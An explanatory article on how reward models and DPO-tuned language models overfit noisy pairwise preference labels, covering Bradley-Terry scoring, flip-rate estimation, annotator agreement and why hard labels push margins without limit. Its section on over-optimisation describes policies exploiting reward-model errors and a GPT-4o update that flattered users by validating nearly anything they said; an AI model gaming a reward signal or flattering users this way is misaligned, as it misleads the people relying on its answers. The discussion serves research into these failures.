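# Overfitting to noisy preference data in reward models and preference-tuned language models, and how the choice of loss affects it

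## How models learn from pairwise preferences, and what overfitting means here

Large language models first learn to predict text that contains both good and bad answers. Developers therefore add a later stage, preference tuning, in which a model learns from comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking one as better. Some labels are wrong, and a large network can fit these as well as the correct ones. How readily it does so may depend on the loss, the formula that turns each error into a number that training reduces.

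### Collecting preference pairs

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers collect judgements instead. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that picking the better of two answers is far easier than writing a good one. *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course gives a typical pair of responses to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The annotator prefers the response that names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones to the one that mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff".

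In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI built one of the early large collections of human preference data. They gathered summaries of Reddit posts from several versions of their model and from the original posters, then paid labellers to choose the better of two summaries of the same post, producing 64,832 comparisons. On a sample of the tasks, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a fair share of the labels would have been different if someone else had chosen them.

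Many projects now ask annotators how much better one response is, not just which is better. An annotator might choose among five or eight grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". As Lambert describes, training commonly discards the grade and keeps only which response was preferred, so a strong preference and a near-tie produce the same record. That record is a hard label, a training target of exactly 1 for the response marked better and 0 for the other. The alternative is a soft target, which can be a number between 0 and 1 (such as 0.9 for a label that is probably right) or a finite margin that training should reach but not exceed.

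Many pairs involve no human. A strong language model can act as the judge, and developers label most of the data for current direct preference optimisation this way, according to Lambert's *Lecture 6*. Other pairs come from automatic checks, with a correct solution to a mathematics problem chosen over an incorrect one, or a poem that follows an instruction chosen over one written without that instruction. In all of these pairs, the "chosen" response is only better than the other response, and both may be wrong.

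### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, a model needs some link between the quality of two responses and the chance that a judge prefers one of them. Nearly everyone uses the link that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. Give each response a positive strength p. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then A's share of the total, p_A / (p_A + p_B). A neural network more naturally produces scores that can be negative, so write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

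P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = σ(m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a probability. The margin m is the difference between the two responses' scores. At m = 0, the judge is equally likely to prefer either response, and at m = 2.2, the judge prefers the higher-scoring one 90% of the time. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

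This assumption about judges can fail. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that it holds exactly when the log-odds of the preferences sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Suppose people prefer A to B nine times in ten, and B to C nine times in ten. The log-odds add, so any set of scores that fits both pairs predicts that people prefer A to C about 99 times in 100. If they prefer A to C only nine times in ten, no scores fit all three pairs, however large the network. Some of what looks like label noise may therefore be preferences that no set of scores can fit.

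### Two routes from pairs to a tuned model

The older route trains two networks. The first is a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output layer that gives each response a single score. Its training maximises the probability that Bradley-Terry assigns to the recorded labels, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(m), with m = r(preferred) − r(other).

Developers then tune the language model to produce responses that score highly, generally by reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n sampling skips this training and instead draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

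Reinforcement learning of this sort needs to keep the tuned model close to the reference policy (the language model before preference tuning), and the standard method is a KL penalty. Training maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

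Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the newer route, and it drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective, reward minus β times the divergence, and use the fact that its best solution has a closed form. The best policy π multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response y by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

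r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Nobody can compute the last term in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the term cancels. What is left is m = βh, where h is the log-ratio gap:

h = log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − log [π(other) / π_ref(other)].

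Here h is the change in the preferred response's log-probability over training, minus the change in the other response's. The DPO loss is −log σ(βh), which is the reward model's loss with the language model's own probabilities used in place of the scores.

A positive h means only that the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has shifted towards the preferred one since training began. Wills and colleagues stress that the preferred response may still be the less probable of the two, and that both may have lost probability.

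Both routes are in use. Olmo 3, an open model released in November 2025, was trained with DPO, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, released a month later, used a mixture that included DPO. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one. For overfitting, the similarity between the routes matters more than their differences, because both train a network to adjust a margin to match a recorded label.

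### One pair, step by step

The table follows the blue-sky pair through training. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), so at each step the pair pushes its margin up with weight σ(−m). The last column gives the log-ratio gap that DPO needs to reach each margin when β is 0.1.

| Margin m | Predicted probability σ(m) | Loss −log σ(m) | Gradient weight σ(−m) | h at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
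| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 50 |

DPO begins in the top row, because the tuned model starts as a copy of the reference policy and h is zero for every pair. The first updates are strong, but the weight falls to a fifth of its starting value by the time the model gives the recorded preference a 90% chance (m = 2.2). At m = 5 it is about a seventieth of its starting value, and it never reaches zero. If the margin moved in proportion to the weight, with no interference from other pairs, going from 2.2 to 5 would take about fourteen times as long as going from 0 to 2.2. The margin would then keep rising without limit, but ever more slowly.

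Small changes in log-probability across a long response can add up to an h of 22. That value means the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has changed by a factor of more than three billion, but over a response of 200 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), it is a shift of 0.11 in log-probability per token.

The margin has no ceiling because the label is hard. For a general target t between 0 and 1, the loss is −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m), and the push on the margin is t − σ(m). Setting t = 1 gives the values in the table. With t = 0.9, the push is zero at m = 2.2 and negative above that. At m = 5 it is about −0.09, which moves the margin back towards 2.2. Wills and colleagues state the general rule that the loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the preference rate, and that these log-odds are infinite when the rate is 0 or 1. A pair that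 one annotator has judged once has a recorded rate of 1, regardless of how a hundred annotators would have judged it. If that annotator made a mistake, training pushes the margin in the wrong direction, again with no stopping point.

### Overfitting, memorisation and over-optimisation

Writers on preference tuning use these three terms loosely, sometimes interchangeably. The differences matter in practice because each requires a different measurement.

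A model overfits when its fit to the training labels improves but its predictions on new pairs stay the same or get worse. Developers can detect this by comparing the model's accuracy or loss on training pairs with the same measure on held-out pairs. They usually train a reward model on each pair only once, and Lambert says they do this to avoid overfitting.

A model has memorised an individual pair if it gets that pair right because the pair was in its training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measure this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained the same reward model separately on each of 25 random subsets of a dataset, with each pair in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. A pair's score is the average probability that the model gives to the recorded preference when the pair was in training, minus the average when it was not. Averages of 0.95 and 0.30 give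 a score of 0.65, while averages of 0.95 and 0.90 give only 0.05, because the model would have got the pair right without training on it.

A high score is not always bad. If an unusual question has a correct but surprising label and the data contains no similar examples, memorising it may be the only way for the model to get it right, and may help with similar questions later. Verhoeven and colleagues cite work in which memorisation improved performance on new data, and theory in which learning is impossible without it. They viewed memorisation in their own reward models less favourably, because those models memorised mostly easy pairs and quirks of the dataset. A model can memorise thousands of pairs while its accuracy on new pairs is still rising, in which case it is not overfitting by the definition above.

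Over-optimisation happens later in the pipeline than overfitting, or at least affects a different quantity. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it as the regime in which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. Observing it requires an independent measure of the true reward. Stiennon and colleagues tuned a series of summarising models against one reward model, harder each time, and had human labellers judge the output. Light tuning improved the summaries. Harder tuning made them worse while the predicted quality kept rising, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. The two terms are easily confused. The caption to their chart says that the process "eventually overfits", although the chart compares predicted quality with actual quality, not old pairs with new.

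Collecting human preferences is slow and expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) instead used a fixed "gold" reward model as the ground truth. The gold model labelled the pairs, and the experimenters trained smaller reward models on those labels, tuned policies against them, and scored each policy with both the gold and the learned model. The learned score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. In the reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it may be a weaker safeguard than is usually claimed.

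Overfitting can cause over-optimisation. Suppose a reward model has fitted some bad labels and now gives an undeservedly high score to one response in a thousand. This will barely affect its accuracy on held-out pairs. But if someone draws 8,192 responses and keeps the top scorer, about eight of them will have inflated scores, and one of those may well win. Optimising for high scores therefore also favours responses that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the same process, in which a reward model trained on noisy labels memorises error patterns and a policy then exploits them.

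Lambert's *Lecture 9* recounts an experiment at Anthropic that comes close to isolating this path. The researchers split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and tuned a policy against the first model only. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's scores no longer carried over to the second's. The two models were the same size and differed mainly in which pairs they had seen, so much of the gap must come from what the first had learned from its own half. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest gold reward attainable before the decline grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

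Over-optimisation also occurs without overfitting. If annotators favour long, confident or flattering answers, a reward model can accurately predict their choices on new pairs and still train a policy to give worse answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated nearly anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. The update's training used a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and predicting held-out clicks more accurately would not have helped. In Lambert's account, that signal overpowered the others during reinforcement learning, and the usual offline tests looked good.

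The causes are harder to distinguish in DPO. There is no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) still reports over-optimisation in DPO and related methods, with win rates (as judged by GPT-4) that follow the same curve against distance from the reference policy as in reinforcement learning. The same network fits the labels and writes the answers, so a mislabelled pair affects the policy directly, and developers have no chance to inspect a reward model first.

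## Estimating how noisy the labels are

Allowing for bad labels requires knowing roughly how many there are. How often two annotators disagree is an obvious but imperfect measure, because they can disagree without either being wrong.

### Four kinds of noise

One prompt in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses, asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Two annotators could disagree about this pair for different reasons.

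One of the annotators may have chosen the wrong label by mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes such errors to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrative mistakes. The flip rate ε should count recorded labels that reverse the annotator's true preference, and these errors are the clearest example.

An annotator may also see little difference between the responses and pick differently on another day. Bradley-Terry already allows for such close calls, since it gives the lower-scoring response a 45% chance of winning at a margin of 0.2. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly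 better. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance, but close calls would produce a difference in this direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that some annotators have no preference at all. Someone who has to choose between two routine greetings will choose one, and the label will look the same as one that reflects a real preference.

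Annotators may also disagree because they have different preferences, which persist however many times they are asked. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found conflicting choices in 39% of MultiPref pairs and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from Nvidia, after excluding pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference. In a sample of these conflicts, more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. "Errors" played a part in 14% and 24%, but the term refers to faults in the responses that annotators missed or weighed differently, not to careless labels. Collecting more votes measures this kind of disagreement more precisely but doesn't reduce it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random variation from systematic variation,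 which a model can learn.

The last kind of noise appears only across several pairs, when the preferences fit no single set of scores.

### Preferences that no scores can fit

Suppose three annotators rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent and made no mistakes, but their pooled preferences form a cycle.

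Wills and colleagues measure this with triangle-curl. They add the log-odds of the preferences around the triangle, from A to B to C and back to A, then square the sum and average the squares over randomly drawn triples of responses to the same prompt. Each two-to-one majority has log-odds of 0.69, so the sum here is 2.08. Under Bradley-Terry the sum would be zero, because the scores cancel.

Preferences can fail this test without any cycle. In the earlier example, with nine-in-ten preferences on all three pairs, the sum is 2.20 + 2.20 − 2.20 = 2.20. With unlimited votes, split equally among the pairs, a model that minimises the usual loss will predict 84%, 84% and 96% instead of 90% for each. Its average loss is 0.349, while a predictor that fits each pair separately would reach 0.325. For the cycle, a scoring model can do no better than give all three responses the same score and predict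 50% for every pair.

Neither more data nor a larger network helps, since more votes only make the estimates of the nine-in-ten rates more precise. Wills and colleagues show this with an upper bound on how far DPO's loss can exceed the lowest possible loss. One term in the bound shrinks as the network grows, others reflect the limited number of pairs, and the last is the triangle-curl divided by 24, which doesn't depend on network size or the number of pairs. They also prove a lower bound showing that, if scores are bounded and preference rates stay away from 0 and 1, any nonzero triangle-curl leaves some excess loss that no network can remove.

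Measuring triangle-curl is hard because it requires reliable preference rates for all three pairs in a triangle, and a dataset with only two responses per prompt contains no triangles. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator to future work, so for now a developer can't routinely separate this error from the others.

### How often annotators agree

The 73% to 77% agreement in OpenAI's summarisation project is fairly typical of human labellers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's training labellers, but only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers.

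Measured agreement between annotators depends heavily on how a study treats ties. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), 58 people compared six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. Two people agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, but 63% of the time when ties were included. Random choices would agree 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them. Ties made a larger difference in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas. Two humans gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite winners in just 10% of cases. In the other 46%, one of them called a tie.

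| Study | Ties | Two humans | Human and AI judge | Two AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Left out | 81% | 85% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | Counted | 63% | 66% | – |
| *TaP* | Allowed | Nearly 80% | Up to 90% | Over 90% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Counted | 44% | 64–65% | 82% |

AI judges agree with one another more than people do, but this can make label noise look lower than it is, because judges that share a bias make the same mistakes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had users compare two answers to each of their own past questions, one written with access to their personal details and one without. A language model acting as judge matched the users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and off-the-shelf reward models averaged 58.8%. Both chose the personalised answer far more often than the users did.

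Published agreement can also be high because disagreements were removed before it was measured. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They calculated it after keeping only the three labels that agreed best out of three to five per pair, and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. On unfiltered labels, Zhang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. These are different datasets, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but agreement calculated after filtering is a poor measure of the noise in the raw labels.

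### Where the 20% to 40% figure comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often state that 20% to 40% of labels are wrong. The main source for this range is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which defines a noisy label as one that conflicts with the ground truth, such as an expert's judgement. Only one row in its table of noise rates covers human labels. That row lists a rate of 19% to 37% for MT-Bench and attributes the labels to crowd workers.

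The 19% and 37% figures come from subtracting the agreement rates that Zheng and colleagues report, 81% and 63%, from 100%. They measure how often two people disagreed, with no correct answer to check either person against, and the 37% includes cases in which one person called a tie. The labellers were mostly graduate students, and Zheng and colleagues describe them as more skilled than the average crowd worker.

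The other rows cover labels from AI judges and reward models. On MT-Bench, the noise rate for AI judges is 15% to 34%, again calculated by subtracting agreement rates from 100%, here GPT-4's 85% and 66% agreement with humans. This calculation treats the human labels as correct, although the row above lists a noise rate of up to 37% for human labels on the same benchmark.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats the 20% to 40% range and cites seven papers for it. These are Gao and colleagues and the six papers from which Gao and colleagues took their table, so the citations add no evidence to the original compilation. Liang and colleagues still rely on the range when they recommend discarding a fifth of the training pairs.

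Some newer estimates fall in the same range but measure something different, which is how often a reward model disagrees with the labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on all the human labels contradicted 25% of them in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. The researchers reversed those labels and treated the result as the truth. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. In both studies, the reward model may be wrong rather than the labels.

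*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) comes closest to measuring an error rate. It reports that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time and AI annotators about 64%. But this measure counts every difference of taste between an annotator and an expert as a mistake. So 20% to 40% is a reasonable summary of how often two judges differ, but it doesn't come from counting reversed labels.

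The error rate is probably lower than the disagreement rate. If two annotators each err independently with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Disagreement of 19% then implies an error rate of about 11%, even if mistakes caused all of it. The true rate would be higher if both annotators tend to make the same errors, and lower if some disagreements come from close calls or differences of taste.

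### What random flips do to the ideal target

Suppose that people truly prefer A to B with probability p, and that something reverses each recorded label with probability ε, regardless of the pair. A recorded preference for A is then either a true one that survived or a preference for B that flipped:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

If one response is truly preferred with probability p = 0.9 and labels are flipped with probability ε = 0.2, that response is recorded as preferred at a rate of (1 − 2ε)p + ε = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. Liang and colleagues prove that this rate is the predicted probability that minimizes DPO's expected loss on the flipped labels. The ideal margin is the log-odds of the rate, so it falls by about half, from 2.20 to 1.05, while the rate falls by only 18%.

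| True rate p | Ideal margin, no flips | Recorded rate, ε = 0.2 | Ideal margin, ε = 0.2 | Recorded rate, ε = 0.4 | Ideal margin, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.794 | 1.35 | 0.598 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

The bottom row gives the largest margin the data can justify. If one label in five is wrong, the limit is 1.39, even for pairs where one answer is obviously better. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1.39 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of about 14.

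If the flip rate ε is below one half, flips don't change which response the majority prefers, because q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½) and 1 − 2ε is positive. With unlimited data, such flips would therefore weaken every preference without reversing any. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that the majority of labels favor the less preferred response.

This weakening matters when data is limited, because finding the majority on a nearly even pair takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many votes as with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they corrupted the labels from a gold reward model and tuned language models with DPO. Ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. An error of a few points in estimating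 ε therefore matters much more when the noise is already high.

Flips also make preference rates deviate from the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry scores can exactly match preference rates of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.988 for A over C. After 20% flips, the rates are 0.74, 0.74 and 0.793. The log-odds for the first two pairs then add up to 0.75 more than the log-odds for A over C, but the model requires them to be equal. If every pair of responses gets the same number of votes, the fitted scores still rank the responses correctly, because the ranking follows each response's total wins and the flips pull all the totals towards the average by the same proportion.

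Using a single ε means assuming that flips are equally likely in both directions. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a more general model with a separate rate for each direction. This matters when a judge favours whichever response comes first. Say that A always comes first, 10% of preferences for A flip to B, and 30% of preferences for B flip to A. If 45% of the true preferences are for A, 57% of the labels will be, so most labels favour the wrong response even though both flip rates are well below one half. Putting the responses in random order averages the two rates into a single ε of 0.2, and most labels then favour B.

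AI judges need this precaution. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 was still consistent in only 72% to 76% of comparisons on significance and clarity.

### Estimating the flip rate

The simplest way to start is to collect repeat labels for some of the pairs. When the same person labels a pair twice, changes come from slips and close calls. Labels from two different people also reflect lasting disagreement, so the gap between the two disagreement rates roughly measures how much of it there is. In the three-day retest, 32% of choices changed. Setting 2e(1 − e) equal to 0.32 gives an error rate e of 0.2 for all pairs, and the same calculation gives about 0.15 for pairs with a strong first preference. The second figure is a better estimate of the slip rate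 because those pairs include fewer close calls.

Several public datasets have more than one label per pair:

- HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, has 40,476 pairs with three to five annotators each. The filtering described above means that an estimate from the retained labels will be too low.
- MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four labels each, two from crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in the subject, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes.
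- PersonalLLM has ten votes per pair, but they come from reward models. They can serve as soft targets, but they say nothing about human slips. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses it alongside the human datasets and discards every pair with an even split, which removes the closest calls.

Datasets that mostly have one label per pair may still contain a subset with two or more. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses such a subset from one of its four sources.

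Expert relabelling can also catch mistakes that ordinary annotators share. The expert should judge a random sample of pairs without seeing the recorded labels. With 400 pairs and a true flip rate of 10%, the estimate will usually be within three percentage points. Experts also make mistakes, and if their own error rate is e, a disagreement rate of d implies a flip rate of ε = (d − e)/(1 − 2e). For example, 30% disagreement with an expert who errs 10% of the time suggests a flip rate of 25%. This method works best on questions with a right answer, because on matters of taste the expert's judgement is just one more opinion.

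Cross-validation can estimate label noise without new labels. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) used it in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* on materials scientists' comparisons of crystals, and the method carries over to text. They split the comparisons into five parts and fitted a reward model to four of them. They then froze the model and used its margins on the fifth part to find the ε that best explained the labels there, under the formula for q above.

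The estimate can separate random flips from close calls because close calls produce labels that disagree with the model mainly where the margin is small, while random flips produce them at every margin. With random flips, the model therefore matches only a fraction 1 − ε of the labels even at very large margins. The test has to use held-out pairs, because the reward model fitted its training comparisons almost perfectly, including the flipped labels, and scoring it on those comparisons gave too low a flip rate. Okabe and colleagues also re-estimated the scale of the margins on the held-out pairs, because an overconfident model would otherwise inflate the estimated flip rate.

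The estimated flip rate was about 5% of 3,504 labels, but 21% of the scientists' votes disagreed with a fixed numerical score for the property they were judging. Treating the score as the truth would have overestimated the noise about fourfold. A second check, in which ten experts judged the same 200 pairs, supports the lower figure. Because the experts shared a criterion that the score lacked, 44 of the 45 possible pairings of experts disagreed less often than they would have if each expert had made independent errors around the score.

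Cross-validation can't distinguish flipped labels from a reward model's own systematic mistakes. As one safeguard, Okabe and colleagues reversed a known fraction of labels and checked whether the estimate rose by the expected amount. If 5% of the labels were already flipped and the experimenter reverses a random 10% of all labels, the estimate should rise to 14% rather than 15%, because some of the reversals will correct labels that were already wrong. This tests how the method handles random flips, but not how it handles errors that follow a pattern. An estimate of ε also doesn't show which labels are wrong. Identifying them is a harder problem that needs its own methods.

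### When one rate misleads

Errors usually cluster on hard pairs. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and humans agreed about 70% of the time when the two models being compared were evenly matched, and nearly always when one was much better. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests its method with a second kind of noise, in which the chance of a flip is 1 − σ(α × the true difference in reward) and a larger α means a more reliable annotator.

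With α = 1, the flip rate is 45% for pairs with a reward difference of 0.2 and 5% for pairs with a difference of 3. A dataset with equal numbers of each has an average flip rate of 25%, which is wrong for both groups. To correct for flips, we can solve the flip formula for p, which gives (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where q is the observed preference rate and ε is the flip rate. For the pairs with a difference of 3, q is 95%, so using the average for ε gives a "true" preference rate of 140%, which is impossible. These labels need no correction, because with α = 1 the noise is exactly the chance variation already included in the Bradley-Terry model.

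Flips are also not guaranteed to preserve the preference order when they are clustered. Suppose annotators favour long answers, so that 60% of labels are wrong on the quarter of pairs where the better answer is much shorter, and 7% are wrong elsewhere. The average error rate is only about 20%, but collecting more labels on that quarter would reinforce the wrong order. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates this kind of bias by concentrating flips along a feature unrelated to the true preference. At an average flip rate of 40%, none of the methods it compares recovered the true direction of preference.

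Errors also cluster by annotator. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing datasets of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent annotators had added only symmetric noise, removing them should have changed the averages much less.

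Some evidence suggests that the average rate is enough to predict overall damage. Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with flips concentrated on close pairs and with errors from an inaccurate reward model. At the same average rate, the three had similar effects on win rate. But none of them favoured a feature such as length, and a single ε can still set the wrong target for individual pairs even when win rates are similar. A developer can estimate separate rates by annotator, by stated strength of preference or by difference in length, but each estimate will be less precise. Splitting 400 relabelled pairs into four equal groups doubles the margin of error in each, from about three percentage points to six.

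## Why training on hard labels fits the noise

The usual loss keeps falling as the margin grows past 1.39, the largest margin justified when one label in five is wrong. The training set contains only individual labels, each either right or wrong, and doesn't include the error rate.

### One label looks like certainty

A single label makes any pair look certain, and a few labels often still do because they happen to agree. If four people in five prefer response A to response B, three labels all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, and five labels all agree with probability 0.33.

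For a pair that looks certain, the loss is lowest at an infinite margin. Whether a model can approach this on every pair at once depends on how flexible it is. When each prompt has only two responses, the labels can't contradict one another, so a model with a separate score for every response could fit any labels, even random ones. The best margin is finite only when there are contradictions, which arise when people label the same pair differently, when preferences form a cycle, or when several pairs depend on the same features.

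The table shows a pair fitted on its own, with a true rate of 0.8 and one label. The last column gives the expected loss on another person's label for the same pair. The two labels agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

| Margin towards the recorded label | Loss on the recorded label | Expected loss on a second label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0.387 | 0.627 |
| 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.809 |
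| 5 | 0.007 | 1.607 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 3.200 |

The best stopping point is a margin of 0.75, the log-odds of 0.68. It is lower than 1.39, the log-odds of 0.8, because the recorded label points the wrong way one time in five. By a margin of 2.2, the loss on the second label is higher than before training, although the training loss has fallen by 85%. Accuracy can't be used to detect this, because the model agrees with the second label 68% of the time at every positive margin.

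### One comparison against a thousand

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) reduce the problem to three options in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0, so under the Bradley-Terry model option 1 beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2, but only one of options 1 and 3.

The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the first margin, with a standard error of about 0.07 around the true value of 1. The single comparison gives an estimate of plus infinity if option 1 wins and minus infinity if it loses. Option 1 is better, but it loses 27% of the time even when nobody mislabels anything. When it loses, option 3 gets the highest score, and a policy that maximises the score will always choose option 3.

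Training never reaches an infinite margin, but even a margin of 0.1 in the wrong direction makes the policy prefer option 3 to option 1. If that margin grows to 10, the expected loss rises by only about 0.007, from 0.582 to 0.589, because this comparison makes up one part in 1,001 of the data. A developer watching the average loss would probably miss the increase.

Their Theorem 2.2 generalises the example. For any fixed number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted scores' expected loss exceeds the true scores' loss by an arbitrarily large amount. In this problem, options 1 and 3 are compared with probability 1/n, so this comparison occurs about once in the dataset. It occurs exactly once with probability about 37%, and the option with the lower true score then wins with probability 27%. The product is roughly 0.10,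 in line with the theorem's 0.09.

The theorem assumes that every option has its own unbounded score, that training minimises the loss completely, and that the rare comparison gets rarer as the dataset grows. The last assumption matters most, because if the frequencies of the comparisons stay fixed while n increases, the fitted scores converge to the true ones, as Zhu and colleagues also state. The theorem implies that no dataset size is safe when some comparisons remain rare. Nearly every comparison in language-model data is rare, because most pairs appear once.

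Short training avoids the problem in this setting. After one gradient step from equal scores, the difference between two options' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). With typical results and a wrong single label, option 1 has 731 − 269 − 1 = 461 net wins and option 3 has 1, so option 1 still ranks first. The drawback is that net wins also depend on how often an option is compared, so an option that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons would outrank one that won 90 of 100. To keep the benefit over longer training, Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predictions.

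### Why a larger β doesn't stop it

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO's regularisation towards the reference policy vanishes as preferences approach certainty, whatever the value of β. DPO's loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the recorded preference rate, so the optimal log-ratio gap h is those log-odds divided by β.

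| Recorded preference rate | Best h at β = 0.1 | Best h at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Increasing β tenfold reduces the best gap tenfold in every row except the last. With one label per pair, every pair belongs in the last row because its observed preference rate is 1, and the optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true rate of 0.8, at which a handful of labels can easily be unanimous.

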